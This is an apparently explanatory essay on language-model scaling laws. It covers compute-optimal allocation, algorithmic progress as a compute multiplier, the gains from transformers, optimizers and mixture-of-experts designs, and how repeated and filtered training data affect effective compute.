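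Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss but trains at 200 tokens per parameter. With an effective share of 63%, the run needs about 1.6 times Chinchilla's compute, enough to train 28 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens. After training, the model needs about 60% less arithmetic per token than Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, this saving offsets the extra training compute after about 4 trillion tokens. A model for a popular product may process that many, but one built for a research paper probably will not.

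Expected use therefore gives two developers with the same budget another reason to choose different splits, so training compute alone no longer determines the loss. According to Czech and colleagues, developers usually plan to overtrain small and medium production models, while the largest models in a family often stay near the best split. Raw compute is thus a better index for comparing flagship models with each other than for comparing a flagship with smaller models in the same family. A forecaster who knows both N and D can correct for the difference by multiplying compute by the effective share.

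### The cost of following Kaplan's rule

Before Chinchilla, the standard advice came from Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they suggested 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Following this advice cut the ratio of tokens to parameters about threefold with each tenfold increase in compute, when it should have stayed roughly constant.

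Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the model's updates as training proceeds. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. A run stopped early on a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule fits its length, so the team underestimated what a model could learn from fewer tokens. Kaplan's models were also smaller, many with under 100 million parameters. Later researchers cited by Gundlach and colleagues also point to the embedding parameters, which Kaplan's team did not count.

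Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule would waste if the 2022 Chinchilla formula were exactly right. Around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules nearly agree, so the waste is negligible. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer following Kaplan's rule would need 3.7 times as much compute as one who splits it well between parameters and tokens. Their formula gives about 7 times as much at 10²³ FLOP and 18 times at 10²⁴.

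The extra compute that Kaplan's rule requires keeps growing with scale because the shortage of data gets worse. Under the rule, tokens grow only as C^0.27, so the data term of the loss falls as C^-0.076. With the optimal allocation, the whole reducible loss falls about twice as fast, as C^-0.154. At large scales, the data term makes up almost all of the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule, and the multiple of compute that the rule requires grows roughly as the square root of the budget. Moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is therefore an improvement in method that no single multiplier describes, because its compute-equivalent gain depends on scale.

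The faults of the 2022 fit also affect these figures. Repeating the calculation with the exponents and coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues roughly halves the penalty at large scales, but it still grows, from a factor of about 4 at 10²³ FLOP to about 8 at 10²⁴.

The calculation also relies on Kaplan's rule, which developers may not have followed closely. For Gopher's compute budget, the rule would have meant about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, far more parameters per token than Gopher had. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which rule many past models followed. Their result therefore estimates how much the change in advice could have helped, and the historical gain may have been smaller.

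### Laws in which parameters and tokens interact

The Chinchilla law adds a term for parameters to a term for tokens, so the benefit of extra data does not depend on model size. Two recent studies contradict this. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and fitted a law, Farseer, whose data exponent changes with the number of parameters. For six test models outside the fitted range, the largest with 25 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla law.

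Videau and colleagues, a team at Meta, propose a smaller change. They raise the sum to a power q:

L = E + (A·N^-α + B·D^-β)^q.

With q = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. The fitted values of q were between 0.31 and 0.45 on two large sets of runs, which means a larger model gains more from additional data. On Meta's own runs, the new law reduced the error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the Farseer runs it reduced the error only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%, and on the original Chinchilla data it did about as well as the Chinchilla law.

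This kind of interaction does not affect the conditions for an index. The power q changes the loss that each contour line represents, but not where the lines are. The formula for exchange rates stays the same, so the law is still homothetic exactly when α = β, and the same equation gives the best split. Videau and colleagues derive the result about the best split themselves. Farseer also changes the contour lines themselves, and its best loss need not be a power of compute. But for any law with a best split at each budget, the loss at that split depends only on the budget.

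The new fits change the path because their exponents differ from the earlier ones. The table's last column follows from the fitted exponents.

| Fit | α | β | Best tokens-per-parameter ratio when compute grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | rises 2.2 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | falls by a fifth |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | falls to about two fifths |
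| Videau and colleagues, Meta's runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | doubles |

The direction of the drift is therefore unsettled, even for a single set of runs. Li and colleagues conclude from the Farseer runs that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute. Videau and colleagues find that it falls, both with their formula and with two methods that estimate the slopes of the loss directly. The direct estimates carry more weight because they do not assume any scaling law, but the disagreement becomes large at compute far beyond the data. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla law fitted to these runs gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the direct estimates and Videau and colleagues' formula give 20 to 40. With γ = 0.36, a tenfold error in the ratio wastes 37% of the compute.

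The exponents also determine how much effective compute is lost to overtraining. The effective share depends on α and β but not on the power q, and α and β are about twice as large on Meta's runs as in the earlier fits. With γ = 0.68, the average of α and β on Meta's runs, a run at ten times the best ratio keeps 44% of its compute, compared with 63% under the earlier fits. At a hundred times the best ratio, it keeps 7% instead of 18%. A correction for overtraining that is accurate for one developer's models could therefore be badly wrong for another's.

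Videau and colleagues attribute part of the variation to training settings. The learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text processed between parameter updates, can change both the measured interaction and the apparent best ratio. The fitted exponents are therefore specific to a training recipe and data set, and a developer who changes either may need to find the best ratio again.

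## Algorithms as a multiplier on compute

A single multiplier can describe a better training recipe only if the recipe shifts the curve of loss against compute without changing its shape. A recipe that makes the curve steeper has a larger multiplier in a large run than in a small one.

Suppose the reducible loss is k1·C^-a under the old recipe and k2·C^-b under the new one, with the same floor. When the new recipe uses compute C, the old recipe needs an amount C′ that satisfies

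k1·C′^-a = k2·C^-b.

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

(k1/k2)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1).

The gain is independent of compute C only if a = b. With the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla refit, for example, a recipe that cuts the reducible loss by 10% at every scale is equivalent to using 1.8 times as much compute at every scale. If the new recipe's exponent is 10% larger than the old one's, the gain grows by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute and about fourfold over a million-fold increase.

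The two recipes must also have the same loss floor. If the new recipe lowered the floor, the old recipe could not reach some losses no matter how much compute it used, and the gain at those losses would be infinite.

In this formula, C is the new recipe's compute, which is multiplied to get effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead use the old recipe's compute as C, so their f(C) is (k1/k2)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b), which is constant under the same condition.

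### Fisher's theorem about machines

Economists faced a similar question about capital. Suppose each firm owns one kind of machine, the machines cannot move between firms, and workers go wherever they add the most output. *On the Simultaneous Existence of Full and Partial Capital Aggregates* (Fisher, 1981) restates a 1965 theorem on when all these machines form a single capital stock. For them to do so under constant returns, where doubling machines and workers doubles output, one machine of any kind must do the work of a fixed number of machines of a reference kind. Each firm's output is then F(b·K, L), where F is the same function for every firm, K is the firm's number of machines, L is its number of workers, and b is the number of reference machines that do the work of one of its machines.

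This is enough because workers move until one more worker would add the same output at every firm. Under constant returns, every firm then has the same number of workers per reference machine, so the economy produces as much as one large firm that owns all the reference machines. Fisher also proved the harder converse, that no other kind of difference between the machines allows a single stock. Brown illustrates how strict this condition is with a classroom, where the sound equipment would have to count as, for example, three times the number of desks.

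A recipe with a constant gain has the same form, with compute in place of machines and the multiplier in place of b. The theorem does not apply to a training run, because Fisher adds up the output of many firms that share a labor force, while a training run uses a single recipe. But it still shows which technical differences a multiplier can express, namely those where switching to the new recipe has the same effect as using more compute with the old one.

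Fisher also considered a looser case in which each firm's capital passes through its own curve before it enters the common function. Recipes with different exponents fit this case, since raising the new recipe's compute C to the power b/a and multiplying by a constant gives the equivalent compute under the old recipe. All runs can still be placed on one scale, but the value of a FLOP under the new recipe now depends on how many other FLOP the run uses.

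### One multiplier for a decade of progress

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models assumes constant multipliers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more tokens:

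L = E + A·(m_N·N)^-α + B·(m_D·D)^-β.

The multipliers m_N and m_D grow exponentially with the year of publication, while the exponents stay the same.

Under this formula, the gain is m_N × m_D at every compute budget, even if α and β differ, provided developers choose the best split between parameters and tokens under each recipe. A new-recipe run with N parameters and D tokens has the same loss as an old-recipe run with m_N·N parameters and m_D·D tokens, which would take m_N × m_D times the compute. The new recipe may need a different ratio of tokens to parameters because the two multipliers need not be equal.

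Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

Their data do not show that the multiplier was constant. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation, and versions with other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time, explained between 88% and 91%. A constant multiplier therefore summarizes the historical record reasonably well, but so do some of the alternatives. Developers also adopted better methods while scaling up, which makes the effects of methods and scale hard to separate.

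Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 literally. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000, and they expect some methods to lose their value at large scale and others to work only there. They estimate the gain from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, at 6.6 for a budget of 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for 10²⁵. These figures are close partly because, in the formula, the transformer cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale.

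### From LSTMs to transformers

Before transformers, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and update a running memory as they go. A transformer instead compares each token directly with the tokens before it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes to see whether the gain from switching to transformers depends on compute.

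The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. The team trained all of them on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. For each design, they first searched for good learning rates at several sizes and fitted a rule to set them at other sizes. They also trained a "retro" transformer, in which they replaced four improvements made since 2017 with their earlier versions. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best runs from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

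| Recipe | Coefficient (k) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the fitted lines to the compute of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77-fold. By the formula above, these exponents make the gain grow about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. They also imply that the curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which an LSTM would be the better choice.

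The later improvements behave much more like a multiplier. The modern transformer's gain over the retro version was only a factor of 1.33, and the small difference between their exponents would raise that gain by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute. Replacing AdamW, the standard optimizer, with the older stochastic gradient descent also left the exponent almost unchanged.

An earlier study supports the same conclusion about transformers. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used published machine translation results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50. They also trained small language models of two sizes. Techniques whose benefit they expected to depend on compute made the smaller models worse but made little difference to the larger ones.

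To compare their results with the 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's for 3.7, and improvements whose gain is the same at every scale for 2.6. At the smallest scale they measured, all the tested changes together gave a gain of only 7.9-fold. A large part of the historical gain may therefore have come from using a recipe with a steeper scaling curve with ever more compute.

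The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 is good evidence that the gain changes with scale, but the figure of 352 is much less certain. By the 6 × N × D estimate, training the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on extending the lines by almost five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total of 3,360 would become 485 or 35,860. The total is much less sensitive to the assumed floor.

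The comparison could also be unfair to either design. Little research exists on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts. The study also includes no methods from after 2023 and did not test better data, better tokenization, or reinforcement learning.

### Why separate gains do not multiply

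Researchers often measure an improvement by removing it from a modern recipe and seeing how much more compute the weakened recipe needs to perform as well. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The model needed 1.17 times as much compute without its newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) and 1.44 times as much without its newer way of marking each token's position. It needed 1.87 times as much when normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, came after each layer's main calculation instead of before it. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

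The separate gains from the four changes in the retro transformer multiply to 3.55, but reversing all four at once gave only 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Both products are too large by a factor of about 2.7, so the four later changes account for nearly all of the discrepancy.

Multiplication overstates the combined gain on both of the available measures, but by different amounts. The fitted curves give 1.33 for the four later changes and 7.9 for the whole step, whereas individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. On the individual runs, the four changes fall only slightly short of their product, but the whole step falls further short than it does on the fitted curves.

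The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Similarly, removing one part of a modern recipe can cause a larger loss than the gain that part brought when developers first adopted it. In aggregation theory's terms, the exchange rate between compute and one part of the recipe depends on the other parts, so the parts cannot each have their own multiplier.

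Measuring each recipe against the one that actually came before it avoids this problem. Even then, the gains do not simply multiply if they depend on scale. Take three recipes in order of invention, and let f_12 be the second recipe's gain over the first. A run of the first recipe with compute C performs as well as a run of the second with C / f_12(C). The third recipe can match that run with less compute again, by its gain over the second, f_23, at the smaller budget. The third recipe's gain over the first is therefore

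f_13(C) = f_12(C) × f_23(C / f_12(C)).

This is the plain product of the two gains at every scale only if f_23 is constant. In a longer chain, every gain after the first must be constant.

For example, suppose the second recipe has a constant gain of 100 over the first. The third has a gain of 10 over the second at 10²⁰ FLOP, and this gain grows with compute C as C^0.28, the rate that the LSTM and transformer fits imply. To match a first-recipe run of 10²⁰ FLOP, the second recipe needs only 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at that scale the third recipe's gain over it is about 2.75. The total gain is therefore about 275, whereas multiplying 100 by 10 would give 1,000.

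### The choice of reference recipe

Changing the reference recipe can change the ratios between models' effective compute but never their ranking, since every recipe needs more compute to reach a lower loss. With the fitted exponents, training a modern transformer with ten times the compute raises its effective compute tenfold if the reference is another modern transformer, and about 24-fold if the reference is an LSTM.

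Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can change estimates of progress. They consider a series of transformers that all use the same modern recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. The recipe includes mixture-of-experts layers, which they assume give a constant factor of 2 over an ordinary (dense) transformer. The gain from algorithms grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

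The recipe does not improve during this series. The 63% arises because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows, and an index based on LSTMs counts that widening gap as algorithmic progress. If all recipes had the same exponent, changing the reference would multiply every figure by the same constant and leave the growth rates unchanged. A figure for yearly algorithmic progress should therefore be reported with its reference recipe, and one based on an old recipe is a poor measure of how fast developers are improving on current ones.

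### Optimizers and parallel curves

The evidence for a constant multiplier is better for changes smaller than the move to transformers. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with four newer optimizers in more than 250 training runs. The models have 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, far more than those in the LSTM experiments.

They first fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each optimizer, but the fits were unstable. When they left out one run at a time, the coefficients changed greatly. For AdamW, the coefficient of the parameter term was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. The predicted losses hardly moved, because changes in an exponent and its coefficient offset each other. Exponents estimated this way cannot show whether two curves are parallel, so the difference between the parameter exponents, 0.49 for AdamW and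 0.34 for an optimizer called Scion, is not reliable evidence that the gain depends strongly on scale.

Volkova and colleagues therefore kept AdamW's exponents for every optimizer and fitted only two multipliers for each, one on parameters and one on tokens. Ho and colleagues used the same form, which implies a constant gain. It gave much more stable estimates and smaller errors when extrapolated. This supports treating an optimizer as a multiplier, although the team assumed the shared exponents rather than measuring them independently.

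Other experiments seem to contradict this. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best ones needed 1.4 times fewer tokens than AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times fewer at 1.2 billion. The paper also found that many reported twofold gains came from comparisons with a weak baseline. Tuning only the learning rate of one widely copied AdamW recipe doubled its training speed.

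Poor settings for the larger models could explain part of the decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that three of the newer optimizers deteriorate quickly with size under standard rules for adjusting their settings, but keep their advantage under better rules. The recipe must include the rule for choosing settings at each size, because that rule can determine whether an optimizer's gain stays constant or shrinks.

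The choice of measure may also contribute. Wen and colleagues measure tokens saved at a fixed model size, not compute saved at the best split between parameters and tokens. If an optimizer has constant multipliers on both parameters and tokens, and developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the shared-exponent formula gives the same token saving at every size only if α = β, which is the condition for homotheticity. α was larger than β in all five of Volkova and colleagues' separate fits. If that is right, an optimizer that makes better use of parameters would save a smaller share of tokens as models grow, even though its compute-equivalent gain stayed constant.

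### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design themselves, so they assume a constant gain of 2 based on earlier studies.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese company, found a larger gain in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models to compare mixtures of experts with dense transformers. The gain rose with compute and when the model used a smaller share of its experts for each token. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts for each token, their formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP. The formula's coefficients imply that this gain grows by roughly a quarter with each tenfold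 increase in compute, far more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

They tested the prediction with a model that has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for each token. After training on a trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that was trained on the same data with about seven times as much compute. This result supports the predicted size of the gain at one scale but does not test how fast the gain grows with scale. Because both models saw the same number of tokens, the test also does not compare the designs when each uses its own best split of compute between model size and training data.

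Research from 2026 has not settled whether the gain is constant. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers (2026)* derives the same exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones, if one counts only the parameters used for each token. In this theory, adding experts mainly changes the constants, which would make the gain a fixed multiplier. But routing adds its own penalty, and this can determine which design is better in a run of limited size.

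Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from August 2026, argues instead that the constant factor of 2 is probably too low. It cites the sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another study's estimate of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but the larger estimate is for the smaller compute budget. The two estimates therefore cannot lie on the same curve, and the gain must depend heavily on the particular design or the dense baseline.

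*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization (2026)* adds that most studies vary only the experts in a model. A developer who can change the whole design may therefore see a different gain from the one these studies report. The paper also cites earlier work in which the benefit of adding experts fell sharply once a model had more than 256.

The measurements by Tian and colleagues are the most direct evidence here on how the gain changes with compute, and they suggest that it increases slowly. If that continues, the series of models with zero yearly progress against dense transformers would show some progress. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, the gain would rise by about 15% a year without any change to the recipe.

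## Data: quantity, repetition and quality

In the Chinchilla law, every token counts the same, regardless of its quality or how often the model has already seen it. That was a fair approximation while developers had more text than they could use. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. Developers therefore increasingly train on the same text more than once and have to decide which text is worth training on.

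### An index for repeated text

Researchers call one pass through the training text an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed a formula for the value of further epochs. They assumed that each repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the repetitions, with a small approximation, gives the effective data

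D' = U × (1 + R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* determines how quickly repetitions lose value. D' then takes the place of D in the Chinchilla law. A fit to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.4. For 100 billion unique tokens, the formula implies the following values.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Processed tokens that one new unique token replaces |
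|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 12 |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion | about 10,000 |

The first few repetitions of training text are almost as good as new text. In one experiment, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

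The last column is the exchange rate between unique and processed tokens. It depends only on the number of epochs, the ratio of processed to unique tokens. If a developer doubles both token counts, R stays the same and D' doubles, so D' is homogeneous of degree one. It is therefore a valid index of the two data inputs, provided they affect the loss only through D'. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues has the form that aggregation theory requires, although they do not discuss the theory.

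### The ceiling on what compute can replace

D' stays below U × (1 + R*), or 16.4 times the number of unique tokens, however often a developer repeats the text. For 100 billion unique tokens, the ceiling is 1.64 trillion, and 100 epochs nearly reach it. Further passes use compute but add almost nothing to D'.

Muennighoff and colleagues discount parameters in the same way. In their fit, the best model for a single pass has about 0.051 parameters per unique token. Extra parameters lose value even faster than repeated tokens, so the effective number of parameters cannot exceed 6.3 times the best number for a single pass.

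The two ceilings together limit effective compute. Under the fitted formula, unlimited compute on the same text can cut the reducible loss by about 55% from its level after the best single pass. With unlimited fresh text, a developer could get the same reduction with about 95 times the compute of that pass. For 100 billion unique tokens, the best single pass takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so no run on that text can have an effective compute above about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what GPT-3 used. Doubling the unique text quadruples the limit, because the best single pass then uses twice the parameters and twice the tokens. The quadrupling depends on equal exponents for parameters and data, which the team imposed in the fit.

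The discount on parameters also weakens the case for D' as an index. If a model has more than 0.051 parameters per unique token, new text makes the excess parameters more useful, so unique tokens affect the loss by a second route. With four epochs over 100 billion tokens, one new unique token replaces about half a processed token for a model with up to 5 billion parameters, but about three for a model with 50 billion. The exchange rate within the data group then depends on the number of parameters, which is outside the group, so weak separability fails for large models trained on limited text, where developers would most need the index.

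### Better recipes raise the ceiling

In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, extra epochs and parameters can become useless but never harmful. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that both can do harm. With too many epochs, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model began to rise because the model was memorizing its training text. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even when the number of epochs was tuned for each. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same effect but left most such runs out of their fit, reasoning that a developer can always stop earlier or use a smaller model.

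Kim and colleagues then raised weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so limits memorization, to as much as 30 times the usual value. With this change, larger models always did better, and the estimated limit on loss for an infinitely large model was 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 under the standard recipe. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. This estimate extrapolates to infinitely large models and to infinitely many of them, but an actual group of five 1.4-billion-parameter models already did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

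The ceiling for a given text therefore depends partly on the recipe. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar exponents and floors for all the recipes. If that holds at larger scales, the better recipe acts as a constant multiplier on unique text, at least when compute is unlimited. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the effective-data formula to compare how much ordinary language models and diffusion models gain from repetition. Diffusion models do not have to generate text in order from left to right.

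### Repetition costs large models more

Chai and Xiong (*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, 2026) directly tested whether the value of repetition depends on the model. They trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. A 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, while a 2-billion-parameter model reached its lowest after about four. Sixteen epochs are therefore better than four for the small model but worse for the large one, so no index based on data alone can rank the two schedules correctly for both. Stopping early would avoid the rise in loss for the large model, but that model would still gain nothing from the later epochs that help the small one.

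In a separate set of 175 runs, they compared repeated text with fresh text at equal compute. The extra loss from repetition depended mainly on

z = R × N/U,

the number of repetitions divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. A Chinchilla law with an added penalty that grows with z had a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for a law based on effective data. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which they had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. No effective-data formula can produce that result if repeated tokens always have some positive value.

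Parameters appear inside z, so the exchange rate between unique and processed tokens depends on model size. This means the two data inputs are not weakly separable from parameters. The new law is also not exactly homothetic. If parameters, unique tokens and processed tokens all grow tenfold, z and its penalty stay the same while the rest of the reducible loss shrinks, so the repetition penalty becomes a larger share of that loss. This departure from homotheticity was small over the range that Chai and Xiong tested. When unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs on web text stayed near four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

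Chai and Xiong also found that repeated tokens became worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The data term in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula puts that point at about 26 epochs for every model. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which may explain part of the difference, so their exact numbers may not apply to developers who use it.

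Fu and Zhan avoided choosing a number of epochs by recording the lowest loss each model reached at any point in training. This approach is closer to an economist's production function. In the product of powers that best fitted their results, additional unique examples reduce the loss by the same percentage at every model size.

The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a small model on each of seven sources separately. By the sixteenth epoch, the loss on computer code had risen well above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. A single R* therefore cannot describe both sources, even with the model and recipe fixed.

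### The best filter depends on the compute budget

Most web pages are poor training material, so developers filter them. Filtering raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so a developer with a large budget must repeat what is left.

Suppose a filter keeps 13% of a pool of text, and each token it keeps is worth three average tokens. On a small compute budget, training on the filtered text is worth three times as much per token. But by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeating the filtered text can make it worth at most 6.4 times as many average tokens as the pool contains, while repeating the whole pool can make it worth up to 16.4 times as many. The unfiltered text is better once the run processes a little over seven times as many tokens as the pool contains. With unlimited compute, the filter would help only if each token it kept were worth at least 7.7 average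 ones.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found such a reversal in practice. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of the sample. The loosest filter required a few common English words and kept 50.4% of the tokens. RefinedWeb, a standard set of cleaning rules, kept 13%, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1%. They trained models of many sizes on each version for various numbers of steps and measured the average loss on three other collections of text.

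The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six at low compute and the best at high compute, where a model with 1 billion parameters reached a loss of 3.37. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it overtook all five filtered versions after enough training, but for a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking four of them even after 100 billion tokens. To do best, the unfiltered sample therefore needs both more passes and a model large enough to learn from poor text without losing what it learned from good text.

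Another experiment supports this explanation. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within individual web documents and added these documents to the sample. A shuffled document still contains information about which words tend to occur together. The additions made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them, unless they outnumbered the original text eight to one.

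In aggregation theory, a reversal like this rules out an index. An index would give each body of text a single number, so it would have to rank the filtered and unfiltered versions in the same order at every compute budget. The car and the bicycle pose the same problem, since their order depends on how much gasoline there is. A data index can still work within a narrow range of budgets, but a developer cannot assume that the best filter in small experiments will remain the best in a large run.

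The reversal may still be far off for the largest models. For models with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch when the pool had 670 million tokens, but only after about ten when it had 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one fixing the number of tokens per parameter and the other fixing the number of epochs. Both methods put the reversal near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. The reversal is well supported at small scale, but this estimate of when it occurs is much less certain because the 240-trillion-token pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest they tested.

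According to Mohri and colleagues, the closest earlier work is a 2024 paper by Goyal and colleagues on models that combine images and text. Goyal and colleagues fitted a scaling law for how strict a filter should be and concluded that filters should be looser when compute budgets are large. Forethought interprets filtering as an algorithmic improvement whose gain shrinks with scale, unlike the transformer, whose gain grows.

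### Why loss cannot rank datasets

Researchers usually measure loss on text held back from the training data. This works for comparing models trained on the same kind of text, but not for comparing different kinds of training text. Code is more predictable than prose, so a model trained and tested on code may have a lower loss without being more capable. A model trained and tested on one endlessly repeated sentence would have a loss near zero but be useless.

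For this reason, Muennighoff and colleagues stopped using loss when they compared sources of data and instead tested models with 4.2 billion parameters on 19 language tasks. Replacing up to half of the natural-language text with Python code did not lower the average score. Keeping only the quarter of the text that another language model predicted best raised the score, but removing duplicated passages did not.

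Testing every model on the same text makes their losses comparable, but it favors whichever dataset most resembles that text. Mohri and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over general web pages, educational pages and synthetic text, and found the same trends on each. The choice of benchmark can also favor some datasets. Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, score poorly on everyday multiple-choice questions, although they might do better on questions about law. A ranking of datasets therefore applies to particular tasks at a particular compute budget.

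### How much progress came from data

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gaps between public datasets. They chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which contains pages Reddit users recommended, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

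At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one gave a gain of 3.7. By this measure, the gain from better data was about three times the gain from better model recipes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a much lower literature estimate for data selection, at most threefold, and leaves it out of the totals because it is too uncertain.

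Patel and Han conclude that improvements to the training recipe and to the dataset are mostly independent. At one compute budget, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. This suggests that a better dataset is usually better under any of the recipes, which is encouraging for an index. But they trained only one model for each combination, so they could not separate interactions between recipe and dataset from noise.

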